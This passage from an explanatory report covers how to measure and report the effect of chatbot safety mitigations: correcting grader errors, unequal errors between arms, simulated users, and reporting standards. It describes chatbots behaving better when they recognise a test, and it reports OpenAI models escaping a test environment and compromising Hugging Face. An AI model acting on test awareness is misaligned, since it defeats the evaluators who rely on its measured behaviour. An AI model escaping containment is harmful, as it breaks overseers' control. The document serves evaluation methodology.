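true rate = (graded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.125 − 0.05)/0.75 = 10% and (0.0875 − 0.05)/0.75 = 5%, the true rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for results graded by language models, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula.

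Grading errors distort counts of rare harms the most. With the same grader, a fall in the true rate from 1% to 0.5% shows up as a fall in the measured rate from 5.75% to about 5.4%, because most of the flagged answers in both arms are harmless. Detecting that change takes about 59,000 answers per arm, compared with 4,700 with a perfect grader.

### When the errors differ between arms

If the grader is equally accurate in both arms, its errors only shrink the risk difference, in this example from 5 points to 3.75. Schultzberg (2026) points out in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that unequal accuracy can reverse the sign of an effect. Mitigations are likely to make accuracy unequal, because a filter's standard refusal is easier to grade than a long answer that mixes warnings with partial help.

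The table shows three invented cases, all with the same grader and the same baseline.

| What the mitigation does | True rate, off → on | Graded rate, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Halves harm and leaves the grader's accuracy unchanged | 10% → 5% | 12.5% → 8.75% |
| Prevents no harm, but replaces half the harmless answers with a standard refusal that the grader never flags | 10% → 10% | 12.5% → 10.25% |
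| Halves harm, but makes answers so hedged that specificity falls to 90% | 10% → 5% | 12.5% → 13.5% |

In the second case, a useless filter appears to cut harm by 18% because it gives the grader fewer chances to make a mistake. In the third, a good set of instructions appears to increase harm.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows how recording errors can distort results, using a simulated drug trial whose true effect was 1.0. The estimated effect was 0.62 when errors in recording side effects were random, 0.37 when the recorder missed side effects mainly in the treated group, and 1.43 when the recorder missed them mainly in the untreated group. The last two recorders had similarly high overall accuracy.

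The best example from real chatbots is *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026). Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, then received follow-up messages that were either neutral or pressed them in some way. An automatic grader flagged unsupported claims. In an audit of 288 answers, the grader had a high F1 score (0.916), but it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of acceptable answers, depending on the type of message. The 33.3% represents only 7 of 21 answers, and the differences between message types could be due to chance.

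A second audit is more convincing because it covered the same 300 combinations of model and question in each arm. A message expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points under the automatic grader's labels, but by 2.3 points under the reference labels, with an interval that included zero. Two other comparisons kept their direction, although one shrank from 11.3 points to 7.0. The reference labels came from another language model, as Crayton stresses, so the audit shows that the two graders disagreed by different amounts in different arms, but not which grader was right.

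Grading errors that run mostly in one direction can still exaggerate a safeguard's benefit, although experimenters sometimes argue that such errors make their results conservative. *SARSteer* (2025) tests a safeguard for models that take spoken requests. People labelled 500 answers without knowing whether the safeguard was on. The grader wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe answers and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. The paper concludes that the grader probably understated the safeguard's benefit. That would follow if false alarms were equally common with and without the safeguard, but the published counts combine the two. If most of the 43 came from answers given without the safeguard, the grader exaggerated the benefit.

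### Measuring a grader's errors

The correction needs separate error rates for each arm. In the third case above, the right rates give (0.135 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 5%. Using the "off" arm's specificity of 95% for both arms would give 11.3%, and the false increase in harm would grow from 1 point to 1.3.

The correction does much more damage when the grader is poor, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for a grader that guesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval entirely below zero. The divisor was about 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for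 the second's. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included the true difference but ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

Error rates also vary by risk category. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that graders' accuracy fell towards chance when the attack, the model or the type of harm changed, and suggests that subtle propaganda may be much harder to recognise than explicit violence. For the study, people labelled 6,642 answers that one grader had already called harmful, and by the paper's counts only 1,437 of them were. (The percentages beside the paper's counts are swapped.) This is strong evidence that graders raise many false alarms under attack, but it doesn't measure their accuracy on ordinary answers, which are usually easier, or how much harm the first grader missed.

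False alarms accumulate when one flagged answer counts as a failure. If an experimenter runs each prompt five times and fails it on any flag, a grader with 95% specificity wrongly fails about 23% of harmless prompts. SAFE-Teen's rule that one failed variant counts as a failure carries the same risk.

People have to label some answers to measure the error rates, and the uncertainty in those labels belongs in the result. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

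variance = [g(1 − g)/n + (1 − p)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + p² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here g is the graded rate in n answers, p is the corrected rate, se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that people labelled. (Their published interval also adjusts for small samples.)

Suppose the experimenter in the original example grades 2,300 answers per arm, and people label 100 harmless and 100 harmful ones from each. The corrected fall is 5 points, give or take 7.9, so the experiment can't show whether harm fell or rose. The uncorrected fall is 3.75 points, give or take 1.8, but that margin is narrower only because it leaves out uncertainty about the grader's accuracy. Most of that uncertainty is about specificity, since most answers are harmless. Labelling 1,000 harmless answers per arm would narrow the margin on the corrected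 fall to 3.5 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to refine them:

estimate = human rate in a sample + λ × (graded rate in all answers − graded rate in the sample)

The multiplier λ is close to zero when the grader is poor, so the estimate then relies mostly on the human labels. Fiedler found this method the most reliable of those he compared, provided each model had its own labelled sample. On the biology questions, it put the right model ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

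Ten categories and two arms make twenty sets of error rates, and even 200 labels for each set would total 4,000. That is still much less work than grading every answer by hand, but 200 per set is too few for precise corrections. Crayton calculates that detecting a ten-point difference in false alarms between two arms can take nearly 300 harmless answers in each arm.

An experimenter who can't get that many labels can still calculate how unequal the errors would have to be to explain the whole result. In the original example, the graded rate of 8.75% would be consistent with no benefit if the grader wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless answers in the "on" arm instead of 5%. That is quite possible for a filter that replaces many answers with a standard refusal, but less likely for one that leaves nearly all harmless answers alone. *RAW* (2026), which studies how people react to refusals, uses a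 grader to decide which conversations contain a refusal, and similarly calculates how much mislabelling would reverse each result.

### Unstable verdicts and missing ones

Alotaibi and Ahmed checked their grader unusually thoroughly. They sent 6,474 pairs of identical grading requests, and in 4.7% of the pairs, one verdict was harmful and the other safe. Random flips happen in both arms, but at that rate they would still have obscured the result in the earlier example of a paired comparison, where only 1.2% of prompts changed. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore graded each distinct answer five times, took the majority verdict, and used it wherever the same text appeared.

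Missing verdicts can be more misleading than unstable ones. The grader refused to give a verdict on 240 of 8,003 answers. A second grader from another developer judged all 240 and classified 167 as harmful. The missing verdicts were also unevenly distributed. Under the main automated attack, 28 of the 300 answers without a safeguard had no verdict, compared with none of the 300 with the guard model, which had blocked nearly everything before it reached the grader.

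Counting every missing verdict as "safe" would have lowered the attack's measured success rate without a safeguard from 74% to 66%. The rate with the guard model would have stayed at 3%, so the guard model's measured benefit would have shrunk by about 8 points. The safest practice is to publish the number of missing verdicts in each arm, along with the results when all of them are counted as harmful and when none are.

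A newer grading model may refuse more often than an older one. Mock and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to grade conversations, but it refused to read the chatbots' reasoning, so they used the older Sonnet 5 for that part. Failed chatbot responses were a smaller worry in SAFE-Teen, because they affected almost as many conversations with the teen-aware prompt (100) as without it (108).

### What people found when they checked

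Taking the majority of five verdicts removes random errors but not consistent ones, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also had a person label 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. The annotator found harm in 494 of them and the grader in 402. These figures don't apply to the whole experiment, because the sample consisted mainly of answers on which the grader had given conflicting verdicts or no verdict. But even on 80 answers chosen at random from those with five matching verdicts, the annotator agreed with the grader on only 63.

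The annotator, who was one of the authors, reread 124 answers and gave 115 of them the same label as before. Replacing the grader's verdicts with the annotator's raised the attack's success rate by 0 to 6 percentage points, depending on the safeguard. The grader apparently missed more harm with some safeguards than with others.

Some chatbot answers are neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful, and a better grader cannot resolve them. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two authors labelled 240 answers and discussed every disagreement. They agreed that only 132 were clearly safe or clearly harmful, and GPT-4o matched their label on 103 of those. The sample deliberately included many answers on which automatic graders disagreed, so ambiguity is rarer in ordinary tests. But a mitigation that turns full compliance into partial compliance will produce many ambiguous answers in the arm that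 receives it. The experimenter can report the effect twice, once with partial compliance counted as harm and once without.

SAFE-Teen shows how high overall agreement can conceal weaker agreement on the judgements that matter, the ratings of the chatbot's responses. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations, with three clinicians per conversation, and judged 658 pairs of conversation and criterion. At least two of the three chose the same category for 612 pairs, and the grader matched that majority on 91% of those. However, most of the matches were cases where the criterion didn't apply. On the 58 pairs where both the majority and the grader rated the chatbot's response, Krippendorff's α was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

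The three clinicians agreed less with one another (α = 0.55), so the grader was reasonably good by that standard. But the calibration sample is too small to support corrections, because 58 pairs across 22 criteria averages fewer than three per criterion, even before dividing them by arm. The calibration also doesn't show why the teen-aware prompt made no difference to missed signs of indirect suicide risk. The chatbots may not have improved, but a grader that couldn't detect good handling of indirect risk would also give similar failure rates in both arms.

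AI graders can look more reliable when researchers compare them with each other instead of with people. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots with simulated users who had psychiatric vulnerabilities. When two models graded whole conversations, their scores had a correlation of 0.91. On single exchanges, the correlation between a model's scores and an individual clinician's was 0.49, slightly above the 0.41 between pairs of clinicians. Some of the gap between 0.91 and 0.49 exists because exchanges are harder to grade than conversations, but two models can also make the same mistakes. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the grader was at least as reliable as an independent clinician. This is fair for single ratings, but the average of several clinicians' ratings would be a better reference than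 one clinician's.

### Simulated users

Even with perfect grading, counts of harm can mislead if they come from conversations that real people would never have. There is fairly good evidence that simulated users sound realistic. Mock and colleagues had four clinicians rate ten conversations, and the model they chose to play the teenager was rated "very realistic" in 7 of 12 ratings and "mostly realistic" in the other five, though no teenagers checked its replies. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, 27 clinicians rated the realism of the simulated exchanges 4.15 out of 5 on average and called only 1% clearly artificial.

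It is easier to make a simulated user sound like a real one than behave like one. A simulated teenager keeps talking because it is programmed to, whereas a real one might leave after the first mention of a helpline. If the mitigation makes real users leave sooner, the simulation can't reproduce that difference between the two arms. Weilnhammer and colleagues also instructed their simulated users to provoke failures, which is useful for finding weaknesses but not for estimating how often ordinary users encounter them.

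The choice of model for the simulated user may also affect the results. When Weilnhammer and colleagues switched both the simulated user and the grader from Claude models to GPT-5, one chatbot's average score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.02 to 1.90 on a 1-to-10 scale. Because they changed both at once, we can't tell which caused the rise. An experimenter could test the same mitigation with two different simulated users and one fixed grader, then compare the measured effects. A stronger check would compare the simulated effect with the effect in a small trial with people.

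### Models that recognise a test

A chatbot that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. If it recognises the test equally often with and without the mitigation, the test understates both harm rates. Recognition can also distort the relative effect if the mitigation makes a test easier to recognise, as a paragraph of safety instructions might.

Suppose the true rates of harm are 10% with the mitigation off and 5% with it on, and the chatbot never causes harm when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests with the mitigation off and 60% with it on, the measured rates are 8% and 2%. The mitigation appears to cut harm by 75% instead of 50%.

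Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case in which a chatbot showed that it recognised an automated audit. This is mildly reassuring, but a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. The result may also not hold for newer models, because the study tested models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Experimenters can reduce the risk that a chatbot recognises the test by using stored messages from real users, with their consent, in both arms. They can also show the chatbot a mix of real and invented conversations in a separate session and ask which are tests. If it can't tell them apart, recognition is less likely to explain the measured effect.

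### Models that change during the experiment

Providers can update hosted graders, like hosted chatbots, without notice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives such updates as one reason for testing only models that researchers can download and keep. If the chatbot changes during an experiment, alternating between the arms protects the comparison, but the result mixes two versions. A change in the grader is easier to fix, because the experimenter can store every answer and grade both arms again with one version. Alotaibi and Ahmed guarded against changes in their second grader by using a dated version.

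An experimenter can check for updates to a chatbot by sending it the same few hundred prompts at regular intervals, but answers vary even when the model stays the same. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran downloaded models with settings that should have made the answers repeatable, yet 6.3% of 700 answers differed on a second run because the computer's arithmetic varied slightly with which prompts it processed together. At that rate, an experimenter would expect about 44 changes in 700 answers and suspect an update if there were more than about 57. Hosted chatbots' wording usually varies much more, so comparing harm rates and refusal rates is more useful than comparing texts.

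### Large effects and close rankings

Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader recorded a fall from 74% to 3% with the guard model. If the guard model had no real benefit, the grader must have been wrong about more than a third of the answers in at least one arm. The annotator disagreed with the grader that often only on answers where the grader's five verdicts were split, and those were a minority.

The evidence is much weaker for the other six safeguards. Five had attack success rates between 72% and 75%, but switching to the human labels moved rates by up to 6 points, so any ranking of those five would be meaningless. The sixth, which takes a majority vote over altered copies of the prompt, had a rate of 65% and probably helps. In a paired comparison, 43 attacks succeeded only without it and 15 only with it. Yet if all the missing verdicts were harmful with that safeguard and safe with no safeguard,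 the rate would be 67% with it and 66% with none.

More prompts won't settle a close ranking if the grader is biased towards one arm. Schultzberg notes that they only make the biased estimate more precise. In Fiedler's comparison of the same two models on mathematics questions, for example, true accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points, but the grader's scores showed one model 4.6 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the estimated gap to 8.9 points.

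For close comparisons, human reviewers' time is best used on the prompts where the grader gave the two arms different verdicts. The earlier example had only twelve of these among its 1,000 prompts, so a person could read all 24 answers in under half an hour. Reviewers also need to read a random sample of the other 988, since the grader may have missed harm in one arm and correctly passed the answer in the other.

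## What a study must report for its results to be compared

Even when the counts are right, two studies' results can't be ranked if they measure things that are too different. In SAFE-Teen, a system prompt cut the failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, a fall of 42%. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, a filter cut the share of harmful prompts that got an answer from 73.2% to 2.4%, a fall of 97%. A buyer who read both figures as "the unsafe rate" would choose the filter, though the figures can't show that it works better.

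| | SAFE-Teen | Cognetti and Krishnamachari |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | A clinicians' criterion that the chatbot doesn't meet | Any answer to a harmful prompt |
| Denominator | Pairs of scenario and criterion | Single prompts |
| Length of conversation | Up to 20 exchanges | One exchange |
| Systems tested | 18 chatbots | One small open model |

A filter that blocked everything would get 0%, the best possible score, in the second study, but it would fail every SAFE-Teen criterion that requires the chatbot to do something.

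No formula converts a measure of single replies into a measure of whole conversations. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down outside help up to ten times, then changed the subject. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of the conversations, so the chatbots would look almost identical in a test of single replies. But the average number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended help ranged from 0.01 to 9.94, depending on the chatbot.

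Two measures taken from the same conversations can rank chatbots differently. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most persistent chatbot but asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. GPT-5.6 Luna, which withstood 8.17 refusals on average, asked in 90.7%. Nepal and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be, so a higher persistence score doesn't necessarily mean a safer chatbot.

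### A shared test, a shared form or an outside tester

The most direct way to make results comparable is for every study to use a common benchmark, with the same prompts, categories and grader. One example is AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, which has a fixed list of hazard categories. If studies test two filters on the same chatbot and the same prompts, the denominators match and readers can compare the results directly.

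The main objection to public test sets is that developers may train on the prompts, either deliberately or by accidentally collecting them with other text from the web. Suppose a filter has memorised 600 of a benchmark's 1,000 harmful prompts and catches half of everything else. It will catch 80% of harmful prompts on the benchmark but only 50% in use. According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), draft guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, recommends "canary strings", unique sequences that help evaluators check whether a model was trained on the test questions. But canary strings can't expose a developer who trained on close imitations of the prompts.

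Others would let experimenters choose their own methods, provided they all document the same things. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a separate draft, supports a free choice of methods because organisations use AI in so many ways that they need assessments customised to their own goals. The case for requiring the same documentation comes from medicine. In *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies*, the CHART Collaborative (2025) reviewed 137 studies of chatbots' health advice, all from the first year after ChatGPT's release. Fewer than 40% reported basic details such as the date of the test or the number of prompts, and most gave too little information to identify the model.

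However, two studies with complete reports may still not be comparable, and the reports may only let readers see why, as with SAFE-Teen and the filter test.

A third group wants an independent body to do the testing, so that developers control neither the prompts nor the grading. NIST started such a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST will grade models on data exclusive to the programme. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS) explains that testing models on data they haven't been exposed to is more rigorous than using public benchmarks. The programme begins with models that interpret images as well as text.

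An outside tester needs the developer's cooperation to measure a mitigation's effect, because the tester has to switch the mitigation off, and nobody can do that from the public version of a chatbot. A tester who sends secret prompts to a hosted chatbot also reveals them to the company that runs it.

Studies probably need to document the chatbot and its guardrails first, because benchmark scores and independent tests are hard to interpret without that information. A benchmark score for a chatbot with unlisted guardrails measures the model and the guardrails together. Running a small set of shared prompts alongside each study's own would then give readers at least one direct comparison.

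### What existing standards ask about mitigations

CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, covers much of what an experiment on a mitigation should report, although its subject is health advice. A survey of 531 people, including clinicians, researchers and journal editors, informed the checklist, and a panel of 48 agreed on its 12 items. Six journals published it simultaneously, according to the EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines. The August 2025 version is a "living" guideline, and the CHART Collaborative plans to reconsider the update schedule by the end of 2026.

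| CHART asks for | An experiment on a mitigation also needs |
|---|---|
| The research question, including comparators | An arm with the mitigation off |
| The name, version and release date of the model and chatbot | The version, threshold and order of every mitigation |
| All prompts and all answers | The number of prompts in each category and arm |
| The standard for a correct answer, and whether graders knew which chatbot they were judging | The grader's errors in each arm, and whether graders knew the arm |
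| An evaluation of harmful, biased or misleading answers | False refusals |
| A study protocol | Proof that the protocol came before the results |

CHART doesn't require a study arm without the mitigation. Authors have to state their comparator, but they could satisfy that item by comparing two chatbots without mentioning that both have guardrails. The item closest to covering mitigations requires the data and parameters of any "tuned" model. CHART's definition of tuning includes ways of focusing a model's answers without retraining it, such as having it search a set of documents, so authors might reasonably disagree about whether a system prompt counts.

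Nepal and colleagues followed CHART and also reported the details readers need about mitigations. They accessed the models through a programming interface with no system prompt, and they warn that consumer apps may add instructions and safety layers. Their results therefore describe the models with their built-in training, and the versions the public uses may differ.

CHART excludes randomised trials and refers their authors to guidelines such as CONSORT, the usual checklist for reporting trials. CONSORT-AI extends that checklist to trials of AI tools. A trial always has a comparison group, but that group may receive a different mitigation instead of none, so readers need a full description of both arms. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, adapt a framework of four kinds of validity from other experimental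 fields and add a fifth principle, which covers transparency, repeatability and verification. NIST is also preparing guidance on uplift, the difference that access to AI makes to what people can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents AI 800-2, a first draft of voluntary guidance on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running automated tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. DCOD reports that the draft stresses documenting settings such as temperature and reasoning effort, and that it describes fixed budgets, such as 500,000 weighted tokens (the units of text a model processes) for an AI agent. If two arms of an experiment differ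 in any of these settings, that difference is a confound.

NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover safeguard testing (including automated tests of refusals) or the interpretation of results. Developers' own model reports have a separate reporting standard, STREAM.

### Matching one list of categories to another

Two well-documented studies can still sort the same harms differently. Meta's results for Llama Guard 3 have a category for defamation, whereas Stanley and Lettie put defamation under false information, together with false claims about topics and policies.

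Suppose a test for false information has 800 prompts about topics and policies and 200 about people. A filter reduces false answers from 30 to 28 in the first group and from 10 to 2 in the second. The same results show a 25% drop in false information under LILAC's categories, from 40 answers to 30, and an 80% drop in defamation under Meta's.

Experimenters should publish counts for the narrowest categories they labelled, with the definitions, because a reader can combine narrow categories but can't split a broad one without more data. Some harms will still need relabelling prompt by prompt. Meta treats self-harm as one category, but in LILAC a harmful answer about it could count as bad advice or as information that enables something dangerous. The best check on this relabelling is to have two people assign the prompts independently and publish how often they disagreed. Stanley and Lettie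 include an appendix that relates their own risks to one widely used list, NIST's Generative AI Profile.

### A minimum record

The problems with comparing studies suggest a short list of things that every experiment on a mitigation should report.

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Model, version and dates of the test | The result may not hold for the next version |
| Every mitigation in either arm, with version, threshold and order | A filter adds less to a protected chatbot than to a bare one |
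| Estimand | "Safety rate" can refer to answers, conversations or users |
| Prompts and denominators for each category | An operator can reweight the results for its own users |
| Counts in both arms | A fall of 100% may mean seven answers or seven hundred |
| False refusals, by category | Otherwise a chatbot that refuses everything looks ideal |
| Grader's errors and missing verdicts in each arm | Unequal errors can create or hide an effect |
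| Intervals | A result of "no change" may be compatible with a large one |
| Number of comparisons, including those left out | Some will look significant by luck |
| Analyses planned in advance | Readers can tell a prediction from a discovery |
| What the experimenter withheld for safety | Readers can judge whether the gap matters |

A study must report when it tested each chatbot, because results can change from one version to the next. Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots, and in all five the newer version stopped recommending outside help sooner than the older one. In the two OpenAI pairs, average persistence in recommending help fell by about half.

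The estimand should also specify which prompts the result covers. AI 800-3, another NIST report, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on similar questions in general. In a filter test on stored answers, the interval describes only the uncertainty about similar prompts. Some presentations of benchmark results omit error bars, as NIST notes in a list of open questions about AI measurement.

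Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) proposes reliability as a separate objective for evaluations. This is a reason for mitigation studies to report how many times they ran each prompt and how much the verdicts varied, since an average doesn't show how unpredictable a chatbot is.

Experimenters can show which analyses they planned by depositing a dated plan in a public registry before they see any results. The plan lists the main categories, the definition of harm, the rules for excluding data and the number of comparisons. Without a plan, an experimenter who can choose among ten categories, two definitions of harm and two exclusion rules has 40 possible analyses. If the mitigation does nothing and the analyses are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Real analyses overlap, so the true figure is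 lower, but it is still far above 5%. Experimenters can still run analyses outside the plan, as long as they label them as exploratory in the report.

Registration is easier to abuse in a bench test than in a medical trial. A trial enrols patients over months and leaves dated records, but an experimenter can run 10,000 prompts overnight and register the plan the next morning as if the test had not yet been run. One solution is for someone else to hold the prompts until the plan is registered.

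### The record for one filter

The following record is for a hypothetical filter that reads a chatbot's answers and replaces any that seem to encourage self-harm with "I can't help with that."

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and dates | Chatbot X, version 3.2; 12–14 October 2026 |
| Mitigations | Both arms: the model's own refusal training and the system prompt of 2 September. "On" arm only: self-harm filter 2.1, which acts last and blocks answers that score above 0.8 |
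| Estimand | Change in the share of prompts like these whose first answer is harmful, when the filter joins a chatbot that already has the system prompt |
| Prompts | In each category, 1,000 risky and 1,000 harmless, with one stored answer each, the same in both arms |
| Grader | A language model. People reread every answer that it flagged or the filter blocked, plus 300 other answers to risky prompts in each category. Among those they found 1, 0 and 3 harmful answers that the model had missed |
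| Missing verdicts | None |
| Comparisons | Six, all shown below |
| Plan | Registered on 5 October, without later changes |
| Withheld | The text of the risky self-harm prompts and the answers to them; an outside auditor has both |

The results are counts per 1,000 prompts. The changes are in percentage points, with 95% intervals calculated with Wilson's method, a standard choice for small proportions.

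| Category | Harmful answers, off → on | Change | False refusals, off → on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information about self-harm | 60 → 18 | −4.2 (−5.6 to −3.1) | 12 → 70 | +5.8 (4.5 to 7.4) |
| Leakage of private data | 12 → 12 | 0 (−0.4 to 0) | 8 → 8 | 0 (0 to 0.4) |
| Failure to direct a person in danger to help | 80 → 115 | +3.5 (2.5 to 4.8) | 15 → 43 | +2.8 (1.9 to 4.0) |

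The filter clearly reduces the harm it targets. It also increases harm in the third category, because it misclassified as dangerous 35 good answers that mentioned suicide to offer a crisis line. The pooled harm rate falls from 152 of 3,000 answers (5.1%) to 145 (4.8%), so a reader who saw only that rate would conclude that the filter does almost nothing.

The null result for leakage is weak because only 12 answers leaked anything. A filter that caught one leak in five would miss all 12 about 7% of the time.

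The harm the grader misses doesn't affect the differences between the arms. People reread every answer the filter blocked, and the other answers are the same in both arms, so the grader misses the same harm in each.

An operator can use the record to estimate the filter's effect on its own users. Suppose an operator receives 1,000 requests a month for dangerous information and 5,000 messages from people who hint that they are in danger. At the rates in the table, the filter would stop 42 dangerous answers a month and leave 175 more people without directions to help. For this operator, the filter looks like a bad choice in its present form. Adding a crisis line to the replacement message would probably prevent much of this harm, but the new version of the filter would need its own record.

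### Disclosure and security

A complete record can save attackers a lot of work, especially if it includes a filter's exact threshold and the prompts that got past it. Under CHART, authors should provide all prompts and answers, which is reasonable for questions about surgery but reckless for weapons requests that the chatbot answered. However, a developer can also cite security to hide a poor result, and outsiders can't tell whether the withheld details are dangerous or just embarrassing.

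Most of the minimum record isn't very sensitive. Counts by category show where a chatbot is weak, but attackers could find that out with a few attempts. The threshold is more useful to them, but a developer can publish the false refusal rate it produces instead. Cunningham and colleagues did something similar in their comparison of combined classifiers.

NIST suggests that benchmark developers share solutions only on request, to keep them out of models' training data. It also encourages evaluators to share transcripts, so that others can detect cheating and confirm that the conditions were consistent. These aims conflict when the transcripts contain the prompts of a private test. The sensible compromise is to publish the counts and give the transcripts to auditors, who should also be able to run the chatbot with the mitigation off. The auditors' report should list anything the developer refused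 to show them, since otherwise the public can't judge how much the audit covered.

Sealed test sets keep the prompts hidden from developers and from the models under test. According to PYMNTS, NIST's programme followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. The owner of a sealed set can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. An auditor can later check the file against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has changed it.

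Even a sealed test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers learn a little about it from each score. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a filter that all leave a true harm rate of 5%, and learns only each version's score on 1,000 secret prompts. If the errors in the scores are independent, the best version will score about 3.7% by luck, and the developer will naturally report that one. The body that holds the prompts should therefore limit submissions, publish how many each developer has made, and retest the chosen version on previously unused prompts.
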